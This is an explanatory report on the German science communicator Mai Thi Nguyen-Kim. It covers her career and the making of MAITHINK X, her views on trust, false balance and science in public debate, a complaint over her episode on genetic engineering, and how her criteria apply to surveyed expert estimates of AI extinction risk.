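# Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim on Artificial Intelligence: Her Programmes and Her Views on Public Debate

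## Who is Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim, and how is MAITHINK X made?

Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim (born 1987) is a German chemist, science journalist and television presenter. She became widely known through maiLab, a YouTube channel funded by Germany's public broadcasters ARD and ZDF. Since October 2021 she has presented MAITHINK X, a half-hour science programme on ZDFneo, one of ZDF's smaller channels. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim* (2026) describes her as the best-known science communicator in the German-speaking world. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of many subjects she covers. TVEPGuides' *MaiThink X* lists the AI episode of 14 November 2021 between episodes on abortion and organic food.

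She has never worked as a computer scientist. In 2021 she told the chemistry journalists Remenyi and Koester that she is an expert in science communication but not in any scientific topic. She found it "fundamentally not good" that the public sees her as an expert on whatever she presents.

### From chemistry to television

Nguyen-Kim studied chemistry in Mainz from 2006 to 2012 and did a research stay at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to Universität Duisburg-Essen's *Dr. Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim wird Mercator-Professorin* (2023). She began her doctoral research at RWTH Aachen University in 2012 and spent a further year at Harvard and at the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied Polymer Research. The University of Potsdam awarded her the doctorate in 2017 for a thesis on polyurethane-based physical hydrogels, which are water-filled polymer networks that hold together without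 permanent chemical bonds. The wider aim was to deliver cancer drugs to the right place in the body. TU Dortmund's *In an ideal world, there would be a ‘right to truthfulness’*, an account of a public discussion with her, says she completed the doctorate in the summer of 2016. She probably finished the work that summer and received the degree the next year.

Nguyen-Kim was performing on stage long before she became a journalist. As a doctoral student she entered science slams, stage contests in which researchers explain their work in a few minutes. Aachen Engineering Award's *Spotlight on Dr. Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim*, a profile for a prize she received in 2022, lists a 2013 appearance among RWTH Aachen's most-clicked YouTube videos. She also taught hip-hop at the university and presented her research as a dance for a "Dance your Ph.D." competition. In 2015, during a research stay in the United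 States, she started her first YouTube channel, "The Secret Life of Scientists", to challenge stereotypes about people who work in laboratories.

Nguyen-Kim declined a job offer from the chemical company BASF. According to the Goethe-Institut's podcast portrait *Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim*, she left research because the evening news alarmed her. More and more people and politicians no longer believed what scientists said, and she did not think she could change that from a laboratory. According to TU Dortmund, funk, the online network of ARD and ZDF for young people, approached her shortly after she finished her doctorate. She agreed to take a "sabbatical year" in science communication, which then became her career. The two accounts are compatible, though the second comes from an event at which she spoke herself.

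Her channel for funk started in 2016 under the name "schönschlau" and became maiLab in 2018. That year she also began presenting "Quarks", the long-running science programme of WDR, a regional broadcaster within ARD. She worked first alongside Ranga Yogeshwar, whom the Aachen portrait calls an early mentor, and then with Ralph Caspers. Early in 2021 she moved to ZDF, where she presented a three-part documentary on chemistry in the series "Terra X". MAITHINK X premiered on 24 October 2021 with an episode on freedom of opinion.

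For a year and a half she had both the YouTube channel maiLab and the programme MAITHINK X. Then she gave up maiLab, as Henschel, Wingens and Dreyer (2023) reported on 20 April 2023 in *Panoptikum 23-8*, a news round-up for science communicators. The channel is now called MAITHINK X. She has also continued to make documentaries. ZDF's *Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim* (2025) announced a two-part "Terra X" film on the chemistry of cooking. She has written two bestsellers for adults and a series of children's books.

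### Public money and an audience of millions

ARD and ZDF, which jointly run funk, get most of their income from a compulsory household fee, so a channel backed by funk does not have to rely on advertising. Monoglot Anxiety's *Weekly Recommendation* (2021), a private newsletter for learners of German, praised maiLab for its good subtitles and lack of ads, and credited funk for both.

The money mostly bought time for research. In 2021 maiLab had a team of four, three of them with doctorates. Nguyen-Kim told Remenyi and Koester that researching a topic sometimes took weeks or months, with several topics under way at once. The team read studies and also logged into Facebook groups to see which false claims were circulating, because she said natural scientists often have no idea what misconceptions people outside their own circle hold. The filming was modest by comparison, as she did it alone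 at home with a camera and a tripod.

The team could also make videos that reached no verdict. Remenyi and Koester brought up two, on the weedkiller glyphosate and on antidepressants, and Nguyen-Kim conceded that neither was satisfying as drama. The evidence on antidepressants is weak for an ethical reason, since a controlled trial with severely depressed patients would have to leave some of them untreated. The video explained that difficulty and did not take a side. Some of this freedom seems to come from the public funding, since a channel that depends on advertising has more to lose from a long video without a clear answer. Nguyen-Kim still has to compete for clicks, though, and puts a good deal of effort into titles and preview images.

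funk's remit is to reach teenagers and young adults. Nguyen-Kim was less sure that she did. She called it a misunderstanding among public broadcasters that she reaches 18-year-olds because she looks young to her colleagues. In her view, what separates her viewers from the readers of a Sunday paper's science pages is the platform much more than their age.

The pandemic made her famous. In April 2020, during Germany's first lockdown, maiLab published "Corona geht gerade erst los" ("Corona is only just getting started"). In the video, she told viewers that the virus would not disappear within weeks and would probably be around for years. It was the most-clicked German YouTube video of 2020, according to Universität Duisburg-Essen, and had 6.6 million views and 50,000 comments, according to the Aachen portrait of 2022. Timing must account for much of its popularity. Millions of people were stuck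 at home wanting to know how long the pandemic would last, and she gave them an unwelcome answer and explained her reasoning. She also delivered a commentary on ARD's late-evening news, and Angela Merkel, then chancellor, publicly praised her explanations.

By September 2020 the channel had more than a million subscribers. Remenyi and Koester put the figure at 1.31 million in 2021, the Aachen portrait at 1.4 million in 2022, and scilog, the magazine of the Austrian Science Fund, at 1.5 million in 2026. So the channel gained about 300,000 subscribers in roughly a year of the pandemic and only about 200,000 in the next five years. Subscriber counts do not show how many people watch a given episode, and they leave out television viewers.

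The new audience brought organised hostility. Before COVID-19, Nguyen-Kim had held up her commenters as a model of respectful argument, and her team had hardly ever needed to block anyone. By 2021, people were posting her videos in Telegram groups and sending waves of abuse from there, and her team began blocking users and deleting comments.

### Making an episode

The production company btf makes MAITHINK X for ZDF. btf's *MAITHINK X* describes a science show without the usual bangs, with a science editorial team, 30-minute segments, a large LED screen, some humour, guest appearances, expert comments and accompanying online material. It lists 14 episodes a year since 2021. That matches 2025, when two seasons had 14 episodes in total, but 2021 had only six, in October and November.

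Nguyen-Kim told scilog that she mostly looks for subjects that people already argue about fiercely, but with the evidence missing or distorted. Her examples were climate change, vaccination and alternative medicine. She said people often cite numbers and get them wrong.

Many people then work on the script. The 2025 credits, printed in Grimme-Institut's *62. Grimme-Preis 2026* (2026), name ten writers, including the head writer Katharina Adick, a science journalist. Three of the ten hold doctorates. The credits also name seven directors and nine editors, and three of the editors work for ZDF. Nguyen-Kim is credited that year as presenter and scientific director but not as a writer, although btf's list for the programme as a whole puts her first among the writers. Her lines on screen are therefore best read as the scripted work of a team whose science she is responsible for, and an interview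 is better evidence of what she personally thinks.

Episodes alternate between scripted explanations with jokes and short films, graphics and live experiments, with an occasional song, game show or dance. In early examples described in the Aachen portrait, Nguyen-Kim bounces through doctoral studies as the video-game character Super Mario, the actress Jasna Fritzi Bauer cleans a drainpipe, and the comedian Carolin Kebekus orders a pizza in a gym. Fast cuts borrowed from social media help the same episode work on television, on YouTube and in short clips.

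In *Wir sollten den Menschen mehr Tiefe zutrauen* (2025), an interview in *Akademie Aktuell*, the magazine of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, Nguyen-Kim said that concentrating on the essentials is one of the hardest parts of her work. She said she notices this with every episode of MAITHINK X, because the team has only 30 minutes and struggles each time to decide what to leave out. An episode may therefore omit some aspect of a subject for lack of time, which matters for anyone trying to work out her views from the programme.

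ZDF publishes some of the material on the *MAITHINK X* programme page, in a series of longer talks called "MAITHINK Xperts". In these, Nguyen-Kim questions researchers and sometimes people affected by the subject. The March 2025 talk on climate policy runs for 22 minutes, and the November 2025 talk on migration runs for 36 minutes, longer than a normal episode.

maiLab also listed every source under its videos. Nguyen-Kim told Remenyi and Koester that laypeople can make only limited use of such a list, because many papers are in English or behind a paywall and some require scientific training. She also agreed that conspiracy theorists add pages of references because laypeople cannot check them. Specialists can use a list of sources to find mistakes, but most viewers have to rely on the people who read the studies for them.

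Nguyen-Kim told Akademie Aktuell that when many viewers write in, perhaps angrily, and have clearly misunderstood the subject, the team takes the blame and tries to explain it better next time. It is hard to tell these viewers from those who do not want to understand. She added that she can work this way only because it is her full-time job and her team's.

One season has to be set aside when collecting her statements. In autumn 2023 she was on leave, and six other people presented the programme. TheTVDB's *MAITHINK X* (2021), an online episode guide, marks the season as leave cover and dates it from 17 September to 22 October. According to a second listing, Episode Calendar, the presenters and their subjects were:

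- Hazel Brugger, comedian: punishment and prisons
- Salwa Houmsi, journalist: conspiracy theories
- Aminata Belli, presenter: poverty and social background
- Oliver Welke, late-night host: greenwashing
- Leon Windscheid, psychologist: masculinity
- Eva Schulz, journalist: transport

What these six said under the title MAITHINK X is not evidence of Nguyen-Kim's views. None of the six episodes was about AI.

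### The 2026 Grimme Prize

Nguyen-Kim won the Grimme Prize, one of Germany's most respected television awards, in 2021 for her journalism on COVID-19. In 2026 she won it again, this time in the entertainment category, together with Adick and the executive producer Hanna Käßbohrer, for the 14 programmes from 2025. The nominating commission found the two new seasons more convincing than ever and their range of topics wider. It also thought Nguyen-Kim was far more at ease as a host than four years earlier.

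The jury began with "Wissenschaftsskepsis", or scepticism about science. It argued that scepticism is healthy, but that people now use the word to hide ignorance of scientific methods or to devalue findings that do not suit their view of the world. It called MAITHINK X the ideal antidote, and praised it for holding a broad audience without assuming any scientific knowledge and for testing even esoteric ideas properly. The jury wrote that the makers, unlike those of many comedy news shows, do not look down on people who believe in such ideas, and that they also deal with problems inside science. Nguyen-Kim said the award showed her team of nerds that its data and statistics were reaching people, and were even fun.

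All this is good evidence of craft, but an entertainment jury does not check episodes against the research literature. The Grimme-Institut's summary of the 2025 programmes mentions climate, homeopathy, migration and anxiety disorders, but not AI.

### Machine learning, language models and ChatGPT

Artificial intelligence is a loose term for software that does things people associate with thinking, such as recognising a face or translating a sentence. Most of it today relies on machine learning, in which the programmer supplies examples and a procedure for fitting the software to them, rather than writing out the rules as in ordinary programming.

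To build a junk mail filter, developers collect thousands of messages and label each one as junk or not. The program contains a large set of adjustable numbers, which are more or less random at first, so its guesses are poor. After each batch of guesses, the training procedure measures the errors and shifts the numbers slightly to reduce them. After many rounds, the program sorts most of the examples correctly, and the developers test it on messages it has never processed. Because nobody gives the program a definition of junk mail, it relies on the examples and picks up their flaws too. If the people who labelled the messages repeatedly made the same mistake, the filter will repeat it.

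A large language model is a machine-learning system trained on an enormous quantity of writing to predict what text comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and training raises the probability of "Paris". To write an answer, the model picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers usually train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it responds to requests instead of just continuing the text. Predicting text well requires a good deal of information about the world, and such models can be very capable. They can also produce fluent but false sentences, because a statement can sound likely without being true.

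In November 2022, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on language models. It gave the public an easy way to use such a model by typing a question. The MAITHINK X episode on AI had aired a year earlier.

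## What has she told viewers about AI, its risks and its regulation?

The only MAITHINK X episode known to be about AI is "Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)", the fourth, broadcast on 14 November 2021. The sources found for this report do not show what Nguyen-Kim told viewers in it, or what she has said since about ChatGPT and other language models. TVEPGuides gives only the title and date, which do not indicate whether the episode covered biased hiring software, machines escaping human control, or something else. There is therefore no documented claim of hers to compare with the AI systems of late 2026, and no basis for saying whether she worries more about present harms, such as errors and deception, or about human extinction.

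She may well have returned to the subject. One television database counts 70 episodes up to 25 October 2026. Judging by their titles or summaries, 32 of them, from seasons one, two, five, eight and nine, include no other episode on AI. The remaining 38 include the season of spring 2023, the first after ChatGPT's release, and both seasons of 2026. The title of "Die große Weltuntergangsshow" ("The Big End-of-the-World Show") suggests it might cover AI risk, but TheTVDB lists it for 9 November 2025 without a description.

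She did not mention AI in her interviews with Akademie Aktuell in 2025 or scilog in April 2026. The interviewers did not ask about it, so this is weak evidence of how much the subject interests her.

Her closest documented remark on regulation concerns false claims on social networks. At the public discussion in Dortmund, she said it was good in principle that everyone on the internet can send information as well as receive it, but that this also leads to fake news and conspiracy stories. She said there would be a "right to truthfulness" in an ideal world, but TU Dortmund quotes her as saying that there is "probably no way to organize this". She relies on education instead. Her remark is weak evidence that she opposes AI regulation, because she was doubting that anyone can guarantee that people tell the truth online, whereas a law on AI can put duties on the companies that supply the systems.

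### The AI Act and its German implementation

The European Union's AI Act was a seven-month-old proposal when the 2021 episode aired. It is now law, and its provisions have been taking effect in stages since 2024. Chapter five, which covers large language models among other things, took effect in summer 2025, according to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, an undated briefing for journalists that cites material from 2026.

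Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities responsible for the Act and adopt rules on violations and on promoting innovation. Germany missed the deadline, which Science Media Center attributes to the early end of the country's coalition government in late 2024. A ministry draft from September 2025 would make the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as electricity and telecommunications, the central authority. Germany had still not named its authorities when the briefing appeared, though it may have done so since.

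Critics of the Act say it holds back innovation, is ambiguous in parts, and is poorly suited to newer developments such as language models. But the Science Media Center considers rules for AI providers important for data and consumer protection, and points to the dispute over deepfakes, in this case photorealistic AI-generated images of nudity or war.

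## How does she think the public should judge contested science, and does that work for AI?

Nguyen-Kim thinks most people cannot check scientific claims themselves and depend on others to explain the evidence. The people who explain it have to compete for attention without distorting the evidence. Her position changed little between her 2021 interview with Remenyi and Koester and her 2026 interview with scilog.

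### The onion model

She compares science communication to an onion. The research paper is at the core, very detailed but accessible only to a small community. Headlines, preview images and short clips on TikTok or Instagram are the outermost layer, which is superficial but reaches many people. Podcasts and longer videos fall in between. She told Remenyi and Koester that people start on the outside and communicators have to draw them further in, so every layer is useful.

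This is why she wants both reach and depth. A good explanation achieves nothing if nobody clicks on it, and a clip alone cannot give the whole explanation. She told Akademie Aktuell that competing for attention with science is like "bringing a knife to a gun fight". The easiest ways to get noticed are exaggeration, bold claims and anger, while science is full of distinctions and uncertainty. She does not want scientists to copy those methods. She hopes that many people are tired of them and would be grateful for a longer explanation, and she calls depth the unique selling point of science. But she also wants communicators to work hard on presentation, because it gets people to look at the explanation in the first place.

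DAI Heidelberg, announcing one of her lectures, called the difficulty an "attention paradox" because without attention there is no impact, but too much of it invites exaggeration and populism. *Mai Thi Nguyen-Kim – from clickbait to more complex content* (2025), which the Swiss Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute published ahead of a talk by her, gives her practical rule for handling this. A catchy title is fine, and may even attract people who are sceptical about the subject, but it must not mislead, since some people read only the headline. This rule is hard to follow when nobody knows the answer.

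scilog asked her whether she still mainly reaches people who already take an interest in science. She said the problem of "preaching to the choir" definitely exists. Her reply was that viewers get more than knowledge from her programmes. They also get images, arguments and explanations of how researchers reach their results, and they pass these on to friends and family. This is plausible, but she gave no evidence of how often it happens. An explanation retold over dinner also tends to lose its qualifications, much as it does in a headline.

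### Trust instead of checking

"We completely overestimate what rationality can achieve," Nguyen-Kim told scilog. Most people decide whom to trust instead of examining sources in detail, which she finds understandable because nobody has time to verify everything. She concludes that science needs to reach the public through people, and that researchers should let themselves be seen as human beings.

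She acknowledges that researchers who appear in public make themselves vulnerable, and in her experience they receive more hatred as their impact grows. They also gain little professionally, because only scientific publications count on a researcher's CV. Politicians offer encouragement and money for more science communication, but she doubts this is very effective. She would rather have structures that support researchers in public and protect them if necessary. She also does not want to force every scientist to become an expert communicator.

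This seems at first to conflict with her other main demand, that people should learn how evidence comes about. In 2025 she told Akademie Aktuell that people need to know more in the age of search engines, not less, because almost any search turns up contradictory statements and someone has to put them in context. But if most people rely on trust anyway, it is not obvious why they should learn about methods.

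She had partly answered this in 2021, when she told Remenyi and Koester that many people believe whatever she says, which gives her great responsibility, and that her work "boils down to trust". But she also wants to teach viewers the difference between a gut feeling, a clue and evidence, and to show them which questions are still open. Teaching and trust are compatible if the teaching helps people choose whom to trust. A viewer who cannot read a clinical trial can still learn to ask whether there was a control group, and to notice when a speaker never admits uncertainty.

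The weak point is that people can trust someone for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A warm, funny and familiar presenter can gain trust even while spreading falsehoods. Nguyen-Kim has described part of this problem. A scientist who talks nonsense at a conference faces criticism, and a researcher has to retract a paper that is wrong. On television, she said, the same scientist enjoys freedom of expression, "and accountability ends". Trusting visible researchers would be much safer if television had an equivalent of a retraction.

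### The fallacy of neutrality and false balance

Nguyen-Kim accepts that science should basically be neutral. What she calls the fallacy of neutrality is the further step of concluding that scientists should therefore keep out of public arguments. Her reasoning, as she gave it to scilog, runs roughly as follows:

1. People in many public debates already use studies and statistics to make their case.
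2. Some of them get the studies and statistics wrong.
3. If science stays out, it leaves the field to these distorted versions.
4. So science has to take part in such debates.

The argument gives scientists a sound reason to correct a wrong number, but it does not give them special authority over what society should do once everyone has the right one, because that decision also depends on what people value and how much risk they will accept.

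Her objection to false balance starts from a distinction between evidence and opinion. She told Remenyi and Koester that scientists may hold different opinions, but that in science personal opinions are "clearly subordinate to evidence". A talk show often seats a scientist who represents a consensus next to someone whose view has weak evidence or none. Viewers see both get equal time and assume the dispute is open. To avoid this, the guests would have to discuss the evidence itself, which she said a talk show has no room for. She concludes that journalists should invite scientists to explain the strongest current evidence rather than give their personal stance.

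False balance can arise from a respectable motive, which makes it hard to avoid. Dagny Lüdemann of ZEIT online, another German science journalist, described an example in BfR's *We need to communicate science more honestly* (2022), an interview in a magazine of Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. She recalled that editors relied heavily on official institutions during the pandemic. When the press noticed that it had become too uncritical, it deliberately looked for dissenting voices, and so created false balance.

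A researcher who studied German public news programmes and talk shows found a false claim in about one in twenty shows, according to an article in Elephant in the Lab, an online journal about science. That rate seems fairly low, but it only partly bears on her complaint, because a guest can mislead viewers about the state of research without saying anything false, simply by being given as much prominence as the other side.

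### Refuting falsehoods and the "right to truthfulness"

She argues for taking part early partly because correcting a falsehood takes far more work than asserting it. She calls this the bullshit asymmetry principle, also known as Brandolini's law. Her example, according to the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute, is the myth that people swallow spiders in their sleep. The institute traces it to a columnist, Lisa Holst, who supposedly spread it in the 1990s to show how quickly false statements travel. This origin story may well be a hoax too, since the columnist's full name is usually given as Lisa Birgit Holst, an anagram of "This is a big troll".

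Nguyen-Kim told Akademie Aktuell that science journalism and communication by researchers both need much more support so that the two can work together. She said joining forces is an important first step for researchers who communicate alongside their research.

In Dortmund, she also spoke of a "right to truthfulness". She seems to have meant that people should ideally be able to insist on not being lied to, which would spare everyone the work of refuting lies. TU Dortmund's account mentions MAITHINK X, which dates the remark to some time after October 2021, but it does not mention AI.

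### The complaint about genetic engineering

The most detailed published criticism of her approach concerns the 27 March 2022 episode of MAITHINK X, on genetically modified crops. Four days later Testbiotech, a Munich institute that campaigns for strict assessment of genetic engineering, set out its complaint to ZDF in *Begründung der Beschwerde bezüglich mangelnder Sorgfaltspflicht und fehlender Ausgewogenheit* (2022). The institute called the episode extremely one-sided and accused Nguyen-Kim of presenting industry propaganda as evidence and well-founded criticism as ideology.

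In the episode, Nguyen-Kim went through a list of worries about modified crops and concluded that none of the risks was unique to genetic engineering. Testbiotech replied that gene-editing tools can alter parts of the genome that natural repair processes normally protect, and so produce plants that ordinary breeding would not. This is a reason to expect different plants, but it does not show that they are more dangerous.

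A more specific objection concerned the episode's statement that a pest-resistant crop might in theory cross with a wild plant and produce a "super" plant, but that this had never happened. Testbiotech pointed out that the study cited for this covered only rice and one trait. It also described modified cotton spreading among wild cotton in Mexico, with signs of greater fitness. If that is right, the programme's statement was too sweeping. Her main claim could still hold, because conventionally bred crops can also cross with wild relatives.

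ZDF's television council, which supervises the broadcaster, answered on 9 December 2022. According to Infodienst Gentechnik's *„Schocker“: Narrative der Gentechnik-Entwickler im TV-Programm* (2023), a report by a news service critical of genetic engineering, the council found no breach of the rules and said that ZDF does not have to be balanced within every programme. But the council also found that the episode was partly a value judgement, had not made this clear enough, and should have pointed viewers to other ZDF programmes with different views.

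The council's criticism is serious, given her views on trust, because viewers who cannot check the studies depend on the presenter to say where the evidence stops and her own judgement begins. Nguyen-Kim said in the episode that it was "völlig bananas" (completely bananas) to judge a new plant's safety by how breeders made it instead of by its properties. How to judge it depends on the evidence, but also on how cautious a society wants to be about new methods.

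Testbiotech's director, Christoph Then, later raised a broader objection, though about a Bavarian television programme rather than hers. Infodienst Gentechnik quotes him as saying that it is bad journalism to exclude scientifically argued minority views without examining the arguments. He noted that the researchers who first warned of climate change were also in the minority. Nguyen-Kim's criterion allows for such cases, since she objects only to minority opinions that lack corresponding evidence. But someone still has to examine the evidence before leaving a view out, and a half-hour programme may not have time for that.

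### A harder case: could AI cause human extinction?

The claim that AI could cause human extinction shows how widely her criteria apply. Applying them to this claim is an inference, not something she has done herself. When she listed the hot topics of the moment for Remenyi and Koester in 2021, she included AI and genetic engineering but said nothing about extinction.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers on this question in 2023. Of the 2,778 who took part, 1,321 answered a version about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares their answers with those of people who attended an event at Harvard University. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a third set of numbers from Metaculus,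 a website that collects and scores its users' predictions.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience before the Harvard event | Almost the same question, with ranges to choose from | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 | Mean 5%, about 3 percentage points of it from AI |

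The researchers' median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%. Since half of them answered 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. The researchers disagree deeply, which the median alone doesn't show. The Harvard figure is probably better evidence of who goes to such events than of anything about AI. The event was also a case of preaching to the choir, since the audience was far more worried than the researchers before anyone had spoken.

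Her test for false balance applies only when one position has strong evidence and another has weak evidence. On climate change, a journalist can consult temperature records and a large body of research with consistent main findings. For advanced AI, there are no past cases from which to calculate the risk of extinction, so researchers have to reason from the behaviour of existing systems and from assumptions about future ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates depend heavily on those assumptions, that experts often give no time frame, and that they do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

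Trusting a credible person does not settle the question either, because people with similar reputations disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Hinton's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10–20% and Bengio's at 20%. LeCun considers the probability effectively zero, according to Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

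It is not even clear who the relevant experts are. Field's survey of AI experts found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts. That may be a reason to give more weight to AI safety specialists. But some of them presumably chose that specialty because they were already worried, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the 2023 survey. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the existential-risk perspective for granted. The surveyors reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they asked about existential risk in four different wordings, and that the median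 answer was 5% for three and 10% for the other. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one loaded phrase produced the result. But only about one in seven of those invited took part, and those who didn't, like Dietterich, may differ from those who did.

Under Nguyen-Kim's own distinction, all these percentages are closer to informed opinion than to evidence. They show that the worry is common among AI researchers, so a broadcaster could not fairly treat it as a fringe view, but they do not show how large the risk is. A talk show that paired LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the risk at 99.9%, would look balanced, yet it would leave out everyone who thinks extinction is unlikely but worth taking seriously. Removing one guest would not help, because the evidence does not clearly favour the other.

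Her argument about neutrality applies much more easily to AI. People already use the 5% figure in public debate, often without saying who gave it or that the question had no deadline and included outcomes other than extinction. Someone who knows the survey can correct that without taking a side on the risk. Her rule for headlines helps less, because a headline can be true on its own and still leave people unsure how worried to be. "AI could wipe out humanity" is compatible with an estimate of 1% or 99%.
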